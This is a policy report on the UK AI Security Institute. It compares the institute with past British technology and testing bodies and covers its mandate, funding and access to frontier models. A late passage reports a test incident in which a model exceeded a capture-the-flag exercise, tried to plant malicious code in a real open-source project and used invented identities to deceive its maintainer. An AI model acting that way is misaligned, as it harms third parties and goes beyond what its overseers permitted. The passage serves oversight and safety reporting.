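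Kelsey shows convincingly that officials had changed their minds, but it is less clear that the government had become good at acting on advice. Rothschild's report came after the best chance to cancel Concorde had passed, and in the late 1970s ministers ordered two more AGRs while refusing to commit to the American design the review staff preferred. Ministers could also keep bad news from one another. In the summer of 1970 officials told Geoffrey Rippon, the minister responsible for Concorde, that it was "not an economic project", but he told the Cabinet that it was too early to judge.

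The review staff did much the same job as a testing body, since it examined other people's claims and built nothing. It was useful, in Kelsey's view, but Thatcher's government closed it in 1983.

### Did Britain have too few experts?

The historian David Edgerton would doubt that hiring more scientists is enough. The British state was making its most expensive technical mistakes when it had plenty of technical staff. Edgerton and other "post-declinist" historians reject the older "declinist" view that Britain fell behind because an anti-scientific elite neglected technology. They argue that post-war Britain led Western Europe in science, and that its governments were full of technical experts and rather too fond of grand projects. In the early 1960s, the Atomic Energy Authority alone had more than 41,000 employees and a larger budget than all the research councils combined.

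A shortage of scientists may still do harm. Edgerton's argument is mostly about the decades before 1970, and the state has far fewer scientists now. But his argument suggests that where scientists work matters as well as how many there are. Most of the Authority's engineers worked for an organisation whose future depended on its reactors. Some of the best critics of Concorde and the AGR were also specialists, as Kelsey points out, but they worked elsewhere and ministers often ignored them.

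### The trouble with studying failures

Another weakness of the history so far as evidence is that almost every case is included because something went wrong. Without looking at successful programmes, we can't tell whether they shared the same features. If eight out of ten failed programmes had depended on one enthusiastic minister, for example, that wouldn't point to a cause of failure if eight out of ten successful programmes had too.

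The Atomic Energy Authority is a useful comparison because it also had successes. In 1956 it completed Calder Hall, the world's first full-scale nuclear power station, on time and within budget. Engineers ran the Authority with generous funding and considerable freedom from politicians, so these features can't by themselves explain why the AGR went so badly. Kelsey finds the same features in NASA, which put people on the moon. He concludes that the main difference was the competition, because the United States was racing the Soviet Union while Britain was trying to beat the United States. That helps explain why nobody abroad bought an AGR, but Dungeness B would probably have been late whoever Britain was competing against.

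Concorde also suggests that an election can save a long project. Kelsey thinks a re-elected Labour government would probably have cancelled it in 1970. Barbara Castle, a member of the Cabinet, wrote in her diary that most of her colleagues wanted to wait until after the election and then cancel it immediately. Labour lost, and the new ministers kept Concorde going. Anyone who studied only the programmes that ended after an election would miss cases like this.

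The most useful comparison for AISI is with other bodies that tested technology, whether or not they failed. Britain has had two in computer security. Two cases are too few to establish causes, but both bodies did work similar to AISI's.

### Certificates for computer products

A company buying a firewall in the early 1990s had no easy way to check whether it was secure. GCHQ's Communications-Electronics Security Group ran a certification scheme to help. A manufacturer wrote down what its product's security features were supposed to do, and a licensed laboratory tested those claims against published criteria. Officials then reviewed the laboratory's work and decided whether to issue a certificate.

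Britain first used criteria it had drawn up with France, Germany and the Netherlands, and later adopted an international standard called the Common Criteria. Under agreements between member countries, a manufacturer could get a certificate in one country and use it in the others. Britain belonged to two such agreements, according to the UK Government's *EU Cyber Security Act Call for Views*.

The manufacturer usually chose the laboratory and paid it. This saved public money and let the amount of testing grow with demand. But a laboratory that failed too many products could lose customers to a more lenient one, so the officials who reviewed its work had to guard against leniency. The incentive doesn't prove that British laboratories were lenient. The manufacturer also decided which claims to put forward, so even if every laboratory was strict, an accurate certificate could leave out the weakness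 that an attacker would use.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had taken over the scheme, stopped issuing certificates on 1 October 2019. The NCSC explains in *Common Criteria* that testing individual products had become less relevant, that demand from British buyers and developers was limited, and that the scheme was "no longer an appropriate use of our resources". The NCSC still accepts other countries' certificates and helps to write the standards. The system kept growing elsewhere, and by March 2023 it had 18 national schemes that could issue certificates, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

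This was probably a reasonable decision, because a certificate applies to one version of a product and software changes quickly. But Britain now relies on foreign testers for this work, and its own specialists get less practice at it. They may eventually find it harder to recognise a poor certificate.

Unusually, the NCSC ended the certificates itself, and it did not blame a lack of money from ministers. The scheme depended on manufacturers paying for it, and they had lost interest.

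### Letting Huawei pay for its own inspectors

In the same year, a different group of British testers found more faults than ever. They worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, which examined equipment made by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff.

The government had ended up with this arrangement partly by accident. In 2003 the telephone company BT told officials that Huawei was interested in supplying BT's new £10 billion network. BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005, but officials told no minister about the security risk until 2006. They knew that the government had legal powers to intervene, but thought that using them would do too much harm to trade and diplomacy. In *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), Parliament's Intelligence and Security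 Committee wrote that it was "shocked" that officials hadn't left this decision to ministers.

By then Huawei's equipment was already in the network. The security services had warned that China might be able to use flaws in it to spy on communications or disrupt them. Huawei opened the centre in November 2010 under an agreement with the government. The committee complained that this was a "self-policing arrangement", as reported in Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. It wanted GCHQ to employ the staff instead.

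Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, decided after a review that the testers should remain Huawei employees. The review, published as the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), accepted that this appeared to create a conflict of interest. But the testers needed complete access to Huawei's code and engineers, and government employees would have found it harder to see material covered by Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers.

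To make up for this, Darroch recommended several controls:

- GCHQ would lead the selection of the centre's senior staff. It could previously only veto them through security vetting.
- An oversight board would set objectives for the centre and report on it every year. The head of the NCSC came to chair the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.
- Auditors with security clearance would check each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for the audit.
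- GCHQ would separately review the quality of the technical work.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* lists eleven board members, four of whom worked for Huawei, including the head of the centre. The board tried to agree by consensus, but its chair could make the final decision. All its members, including Huawei's own executives, approved the annual reports from 2018 to 2020, which makes the criticism in them more credible.

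The accountancy firm Ernst & Young carried out the audits, which checked whether Huawei could interfere with the centre through its budget, recruitment, purchasing, testing plans or reports. It found no major concerns, only small problems. In 2019 Huawei was late with eight of the 57 hardware and software items the centre had requested. On three occasions Huawei also received a report before the NCSC or the network operators did, though the centre had rated the faults in those reports as low impact.

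These are good results, but the audit was narrow. The board had agreed that the auditors would not assess the quality of the testing or whether the whole arrangement was appropriate. The auditors also took the centre's budget as given, although the centre had to agree it with Huawei. There is little sign that Huawei used this influence to underfund the centre. Huawei increased the budget by 60% in 2018, partly to pay for a move to a larger building, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. The centre had about 40 staff in most of these years, and the NCSC repeatedly called their work world-class.

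### What the Huawei centre found

In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated" (*2016 Annual Report*). Two years later it could give only "limited assurance" (*Annual Report 2018*).

One reason was that the testers mostly examined source code, the readable text that programmers write. British networks ran the binary, the set of machine instructions that other software produces from source code. The inspections were useful only if the testers knew that the code they examined had produced that binary. The obvious check was to build the product themselves and compare their binary with the one in use.

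The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Even with the full code, Huawei's own engineers couldn't reliably build the same product twice. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide all the code, and finished resending it during 2017.

So for about six years the centre inspected incomplete code. This was not necessarily an attempt to hide anything, and the NCSC did not think the Chinese state had caused the faults it found. But Darroch's 2013 review called Huawei's cooperation "exemplary", and three years later the board was still satisfied. The people overseeing the centre were slow to understand how little it could guarantee, even though its staff worked inside the company.

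The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. HCSEC had examined 39 products in 2018, up from 27 the year before, and had told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, some of which had persisted from earlier versions. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software, but the board noted that the company hadn't said what the money was for.

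In 2019 the centre made its worst discovery, a set of faults in Huawei's equipment for fixed-line networks. Outsiders could reach the faulty code, and operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei fixed the faults on time but added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defences. That year the centre also matched the source code to the binary for eight product builds, and Huawei corrected many individual faults, but the board still had no confidence that the company was changing the way it worked.

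The centre was therefore good at finding problems but much less effective at getting Huawei to prevent them. The NCSC had been complaining about the quality of the code since 2011. The board also had no say in what operators bought. One operator installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite the problems the centre had found, and by the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2018 report, it had still not moved to a version the centre could evaluate.

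In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. Ten years of testing had given it a detailed understanding of Huawei's equipment, but tighter American trade sanctions forced the decision, and the oversight board had no part in it. The NCSC feared that the sanctions would make Huawei redesign its products with unfamiliar parts and that the centre could no longer vouch for some of them.

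The sanctions also affected the testers. Their centre belonged to Huawei's British company, so it was on the American blacklist too and had trouble getting some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved it to a new company, which the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* describes as the only way to keep it running. A contract dispute that year also limited which products the NCSC could choose to test. The board insisted that the NCSC must be able to "decide freely", but the testing had always depended on Huawei's cooperation.

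### Which lessons carry over to testing AI

The lessons about winning markets don't apply to an organisation that tests AI, which doesn't need customers around the world. Kelsey's advice to avoid racing a superpower if anything supports having a body like AISI, because a medium-sized country that buys its AI from abroad still has to decide whether to trust that AI.

Weak demand is a poor reason to close a testing body, which may be doing valuable work even when the companies it tests would prefer to do without it. Concorde was different, because officials could see that it should be cut when airlines didn't want it. Particular tests do go out of date, as the NCSC decided its certificates had. A government can safely drop an old test if it keeps the people who would design the next one.

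The Huawei centre's main method, reading source code to look for mistakes, will not transfer easily to AI either. An AI model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read line by line, so AISI has to rely more on watching what the model does. AISI still needs to know whether the model it tested is the one the company released, and the Huawei centre took years to answer the equivalent question.

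Huawei also had strong reasons to cooperate. It wanted to keep selling to British operators, and the Intelligence and Security Committee thought Huawei was using its good relations with Britain to win contracts elsewhere. American AI companies probably need British approval less, so AISI may find it harder to get the same depth of access.

Builders and testers both need steady funding, staff who stay long enough to train others, and a way to get bad news to the people who can act on it. The officials who worried about the pressure vessel had no way to do this. In the Huawei case, the officials who knew about the risk kept it to themselves until after BT had signed the contract.

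Independence matters more for a tester than for a builder. Engineers who believe in their own design may work harder on it. The Atomic Energy Authority's engineers built Calder Hall very well, but they were a poor choice to decide whether an American reactor was better. The Huawei centre shows that testers can be honest while the company they examine pays their salaries. But it took a government chairman, outside auditors and a separate technical review to make their honesty believable, and Huawei still controlled what the testers could see.

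A tester's failures are also harder to notice than a builder's. Everyone could see that Dungeness B was late and that airlines weren't buying Concorde. A testing body that has lost its best staff, or sees only part of the product, can keep publishing reassuring reports, and from outside it looks much like a capable body that has found nothing wrong. The Huawei centre's overseers were satisfied for years before they understood the problem with the source code, and they had far better information than Parliament or the public.

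## How secure are the AI Security Institute's mandate, home and budget?

The ministers who control AISI, the work they ask it to do and the money they give it have all changed since 2023, and none of these changes needed an Act of Parliament. Outsiders can see these changes more easily than they can tell whether AISI is good at testing AI.

### From taskforce to security institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers wanted the taskforce to make these models safe and to help Britain build and use them. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

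In November Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the safety research and testing, while other officials in DSIT took over finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the British AI industry. This much narrower job probably helped the institute, because it no longer had to promote the technology it was testing.

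Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described the institute as a directorate of DSIT. A directorate is a division of a ministry and has no separate legal existence, so a minister can rename it, move it or change its work with an announcement.

Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, seven months after Labour took office. In a statement to Parliament, he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which other parts of DSIT dealt with.

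The word "always" is doubtful, because the institute's founding paper had named effects on society as one of four areas for early testing. The UK government's press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also made the policy sound newer than Kyle did, announcing that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI.

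In practice, the institute gained more than it lost. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and Kyle promised closer work with the defence laboratory Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre. Research on how AI might escape human control continued under the new name. In June 2026 the institute still listed work on "human influence", meaning the use of AI to change people's views, and on how society could become more resilient. Some research on society therefore survived, but ministers had publicly ruled out part of the subject, so a researcher there who wanted to study bias would have had trouble justifying it.

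### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and most digital policy went to the culture department. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and responsibility for getting the civil service to use AI.

Burnham was also reorganising the centre of government. According to the UK government, a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet would combine Number 10 with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the Prime Minister directly. It would include a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI, to set overall strategy.

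The government announced no cut to AISI's testing or staff, and the main change was in which departments the institute dealt with. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a letter from three ministers in September placed AISI in the Prime Minister's new office. The business department took over AI infrastructure and the culture department took over cyber security policy. DSIT had been responsible for all three. AISI relies on priority access to publicly funded supercomputers and does much of its testing on cyber attacks, so it now has to settle some matters with other departments that one secretary of state could have decided.

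The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet and works for both the Prime Minister's office and the business department. Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser and science minister at DSIT, chairs the AI Taskforce. In July, Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that it was unclear how much of AI policy Narayan would oversee day to day. The September letter answered some of this, but it also stated that a "small number of policy areas" still had no home and that some DSIT staff did not know where they would work. At the end of November, AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

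AISI's new position has given it easier access to the Prime Minister. On 29 November its directors wrote to Burnham, and the next day he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that these abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham then announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Parliament heard the warning within a day, whereas ministers had waited years to hear officials' concerns about Huawei.

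Burnham also gave the institute the new tasks of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and offering its expertise to other countries. Two weeks earlier, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) had recommended a larger role for AISI in supporting British companies that test AI, but warned against overstretching its technical staff. Writing standards takes time from the staff who run the tests, and the institute will find it hard to refuse such work because it depends on the Prime Minister's support.

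In October the government announced two other new bodies that will work in areas close to AISI's: a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab and a £70 million centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems. Neither is meant to test frontier models, so they don't duplicate AISI, but a future minister looking for savings could argue that AISI's biological and cyber work belongs with them.

### Who has run it

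Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who came from Downing Street in 2023 to run the taskforce, was the institute's first director. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over as interim director and still held the post in June 2026. By 29 November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser when the government created the institute.

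An interim director can run an organisation well, but is in a weaker position to make long-term promises to staff or resist a minister. AISI had an interim director when the government abolished its department. It then lost another senior leader when Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September "due to personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The reorganisation was not the stated reason, and Leung stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

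The leadership has been more stable than the changes of title suggest. Ilott now leads the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), so the official in charge of AI strategy has worked inside the institute. Hogarth was still the institute's chair in June 2026, three years after joining the earlier taskforce that became AISI. Britain's AI policy depends on a small group of people who keep returning in different jobs. That has helped AISI through two changes of prime minister, but it could lose much of its influence if a few of them left.

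### What the budget adds up to

The first £100 million was a starting sum for the taskforce rather than an annual budget. The institute's founding paper promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

In the June 2025 spending review, Labour allocated £240 million to AISI out of £2 billion for its AI plan, Civil Service World reported. Highways Magazine gives the period for the £2 billion as 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share is spread evenly over the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million AISI reports. The difference may be because AISI counts some money from elsewhere or receives more in some years than in others.

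A four-year budget is much firmer than the promise behind the Edinburgh supercomputer, but a later Chancellor can still change it. Even without cuts, a budget flat in cash terms buys less each year, and AISI has to hire from an industry where pay has been rising.

In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) calls this an "additional" investment but does not divide it by year, so the effect on the annual budget depends on how long the money is meant to last. If it starts in April 2027 and runs until the current plans end in 2030, it adds £40 million a year and raises the total by roughly 60%, to about £106 million. Over five years it would add £24 million a year, for a total of £90 million. If much of it pays for equipment, the budget for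 staff may hardly change.

Adding the £120 million to the government's other figures would be a mistake. The Prime Minister's Office says the Budget put £500 million into cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the £120 million is presumably part of that. The same announcement puts earlier spending review funding at £200 million, less than the £240 million reported for AISI alone, so the two figures must cover different things.

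Even on the slower schedule, this is a large increase for an organisation with a little over 100 technical staff. But if AISI hires people with temporary money, it will need new funding to keep paying them when that money runs out. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) leaves the government's longer-term vision to a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review. That review will show whether ministers regard the extra money as AISI's normal level of funding.

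### Was it a mistake to break up DSIT?

Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the department was a rare example of a reorganisation with a clear purpose. It put AI, other new technologies and the government's own digital services under one secretary of state. DSIT had little influence at first and took time to absorb the digital services, but it had finally got through these problems when Burnham closed it. Dunlop calls the closure "government short-termism".

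Reorganisations are also expensive, because departments have to buy new computer systems, align different pay scales and work less productively for months. Dunlop writes that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, though this is a general figure and not an estimate for DSIT. One consultant who works with the government told Ball in July that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

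The government's main argument was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy". Ministers reasoned that if every department needs technology, the expertise should sit with the people responsible for business, culture and public services. They also wanted a stronger centre of government that could push the whole civil service to adopt AI.

This is a better argument for moving science to the business department than for dividing AI among several departments. If AI affects everything, someone still has to coordinate policy on it, and DSIT already did. But Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government quoted by Ball, listed DSIT's problems as low morale, constant restructuring, slow progress and too much deference to American technology companies.

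The history of the Government Digital Service, which modernised public websites, suggests that the Cabinet Office gives a technical team influence when a senior minister cares about its work, and much less when none does. The service started there in 2011. Ball credits its early success to the Cabinet Office's power over reluctant departments, while Dunlop points out that the service struggled to change government from there. Both are probably right about different periods. Francis Maude, the minister who had backed the service, left the Cabinet Office in 2015, and the service was never as powerful again.

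Nick Hillman, who runs the Higher Education Policy Institute and used to advise the universities minister, is less worried. In *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster*, Hillman (2026) agrees that reorganisations are disruptive and often a way to avoid harder decisions, but notes that science and research fared fairly well in the business department from 2009 to 2023. He thinks the choice of department matters less than whether the people in charge are competent, work well with other ministers, and "have the ear of No 10 and the Treasury".

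Hillman was writing about universities, but by this standard AISI did well in the months after the move. The Prime Minister takes its advice, the Chancellor has given it more money, and its first director runs the AI Taskforce. Dunlop's criticisms apply more to AI policy as a whole than to AISI, which moved as a complete team and kept its main job. But AISI's support depends on people who will eventually leave. If Hillman is right, its position could be excellent this year and poor after the next reshuffle, without any formal change to the institute.

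Hillman also recalls that the Institute for Government recommended in 2010 that Parliament should vote on large reorganisations before they take effect. Ministers would then have had to explain in advance where each DSIT team was going, though a vote would not have saved the department from a government with a majority.

### Three prime ministers in three years

There is a good case that AISI is already secure. It has worked under Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham, and survived a change of governing party. Burnham credited Sunak with creating it and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, and that several national institutes use AISI's testing software. Closing it would embarrass a government that wants to lead international talks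 on AI.

The best evidence for this view comes from the summer of 2024, when Labour shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer but kept AISI. Both came from the same department under the same Conservative prime minister, Sunak, so neither support for AI nor opposition to his projects can alone explain both decisions. But closing AISI would have saved less per year than a tenth of the supercomputer's cost.

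AISI has survived under three prime ministers, but all three found it useful. Sunak used it to make Britain a leader on AI safety, Starmer's government presented it as protection for national security and economic growth, and Burnham wants it to support his plans for the G20. Public concern about AI was also growing for most of this time. AISI's survival is therefore weak evidence about what would happen under a prime minister who was sceptical of it or had other priorities.

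AISI is also too young for its survival to be much evidence that it is secure. In December 2026 it is just over three years old, or about three years and eight months counting the taskforce. It has outlasted DSIT, which existed for less than three and a half years, but several earlier programmes also looked healthy at this age.

| Programme | How long it lasted | Position after about three years |
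|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Technology | Six years, 1964–70 | Arranging the merger that formed ICL |
| Inmos, under state ownership | Six years, 1978–84 | About a year from opening its factory in Newport |
| Alvey Programme | Seven years, 1983–90 | Most of its money committed, and a committee planning its successor |
| Central Policy Review Staff | Twelve years, 1971–83 | Still advising the Cabinet after Heath, its founder, lost office |

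The Central Policy Review Staff, Rothschild's old unit, is the closest match to AISI's present situation. Like AISI, it sat in the Cabinet Office and had no statutory basis. It too served three prime ministers, Heath, Wilson and Callaghan, and survived a change of governing party. Thatcher kept it for four years and closed it after winning the 1983 election.

AISI has some advantages over that unit. Other departments and governments can use the information from its tests, and AI companies fix some of the weaknesses it finds. These users would probably object if a prime minister tried to close it, but they would have much less reason to notice if ministers kept the name and let the budget shrink.

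## Can the institute stay independent of the companies and governments it relies on?

Ministers can give AISI a budget and a place near the Prime Minister, but the models it tests belong to a small number of companies, most of them American, and AISI has no legal power to make them share their models. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a major model without letting AISI test it first. Later that month, news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them.

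### What AISI has to ask for

AISI most needs access to models before their release. It can use a released model like any other customer, but by then criminals can too, and the company has already decided that its safeguards are good enough. AISI also needs versions that customers never see, because companies normally make their models refuse dangerous requests. To find out how much a model could contribute to a cyber attack, testers have to ask the company for a version with those safeguards turned off.

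Testers need to know how the safeguards work in order to attack them. By September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). It also gave them data from its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material.

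Thorough tests use a lot of computing power. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that capping how much an AI agent can use changes its measured abilities, so a tester with limited computing power may underestimate a model. AISI has priority on publicly funded supercomputers, but this is little help with a closed model, which normally runs on machines that its developer owns or rents. Researchers estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

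AISI also needs to be able to publish. A company that hands over an unreleased model and confidential details of its defences will usually want to check what AISI writes about them. Some of the changes it requests will be reasonable, since a full account of a weakness could help attackers exploit it.

All of this rests on voluntary agreements. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It signed a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A memorandum of understanding usually records both sides' intentions and rarely gives either a right it could enforce in court. AISI also does joint research with some of the companies it tests, which is common for scientists but unusual for an inspector. In 2025, for example,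 it worked with Anthropic on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training material.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test open-weight models without asking anyone, because their developers publish the files needed to run them. In 2026 it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If every American company stopped cooperating, AISI could still use open models to study roughly what the companies' best models could do half a year earlier. That would keep its researchers in practice, but the results would come too late to warn ministers about a new danger.

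### How access broke down in 2026

In April AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The American government was becoming more protective of such models. In early June the White House published an executive order inviting companies to show it their most powerful models before any other partner. The order described this as voluntary and set the threshold for inclusion in secret. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI,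 explains that Anthropic cut off every customer because it was difficult to separate them by nationality. Lutnick's order also applied inside the United States, so British staff at AISI's San Francisco office, announced in 2024, would have had no special claim to access.

Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organisations, so for a while the institute had better access than most of Anthropic's customers.

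The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July, warned that Britain might not be able to count "even on its allies" for access to technologies. The committee soon had more reason for concern. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that American officials met technology companies in August to finalise a pre-release security review of closed models.

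Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had let comparable American bodies test the model before the release, but not AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never left AISI out before. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access "as quickly as possible".

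On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the story the next day. On 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request covered these models too, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

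It is still unclear why AISI missed Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, blames the White House request, and Anthropic's mention of the American government fits that explanation. But OpenAI released its most advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, in the same week as Mythos 5.1, and let AISI test it just before release. The official who spoke to Politico said American policy had been to review models first "with every new frontier model". Either American agencies had already finished reviewing Astra, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

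On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. American companies could again show AISI their models before release without falling out with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give for the loss of access is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had lacked access to at least one important model for 40 days, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

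Those weeks mattered because AISI had recently found Mythos 5 behaving badly in a test. Anthropic then reported that in its own simulations the new version took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI couldn't check this improvement because it didn't have access to the new version.

In September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, predicted more refusals and called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The reversal in October weakens that prediction but doesn't refute it. The White House only gave the companies permission to share, and could withdraw it just as quickly. Even under a British law requiring access, an American company whose own government told it to refuse would have to choose which government to obey.

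### What AISI gets by cooperating

In July 2026 AISI described how its staff had attacked the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their models. A company doesn't sell these monitors, so an inspector with a legal right to examine its products might never see them. The company would also have less reason to tell someone who could fine it how the monitors worked.

Cooperation has also led to fixes. Anthropic used government testers' findings to improve its defences, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release.

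The most useful example began as an accident in a test that AISI ran on Mythos 5 during the summer. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had left the internet connected, as it normally did in these tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm.

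AISI published an account of the incident on 4 August. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls had contributed, paused some of its outside cyber tests and tightened its monitoring. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests and made other security changes. In October each organisation published its own analysis of why the model had acted as it did. An inspector could have found the same behaviour, but Anthropic might then have spent those months arguing about blame.

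The incident also gave companies a legitimate reason to be careful about sharing models with AISI. If AISI can't contain a model during a test, giving it access to a more powerful one is risky for the developer and the public. AISI's access therefore depends on its security as well as on the companies' goodwill.

The European Union's AI Office is a useful comparison because it has published legal powers to demand information and evaluate models. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. AISI's friendlier approach had got it the model sooner, and by then it had already published its account of the incident. But ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so its delay is weak evidence of how well the office's legal powers work.

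### Is there any sign that AISI softens its findings?

The worry is that this approach will make AISI avoid upsetting the companies that supply the models it tests. Without publishing anything false, its staff might soften their wording, hold back an awkward result until after a product launch, or skip a test that was likely to cause trouble. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said in September that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, calls the arrangement a system of patronage that depends on American companies and perhaps on the American government.

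The British government was careful after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's latest model. Officials drafted a similarly polite line about ICL Pathway in the 1990s, when they were already in court with its parent company. A department that wants access back has little to gain from a public quarrel, so its statements are a poor guide to how serious the problem is.

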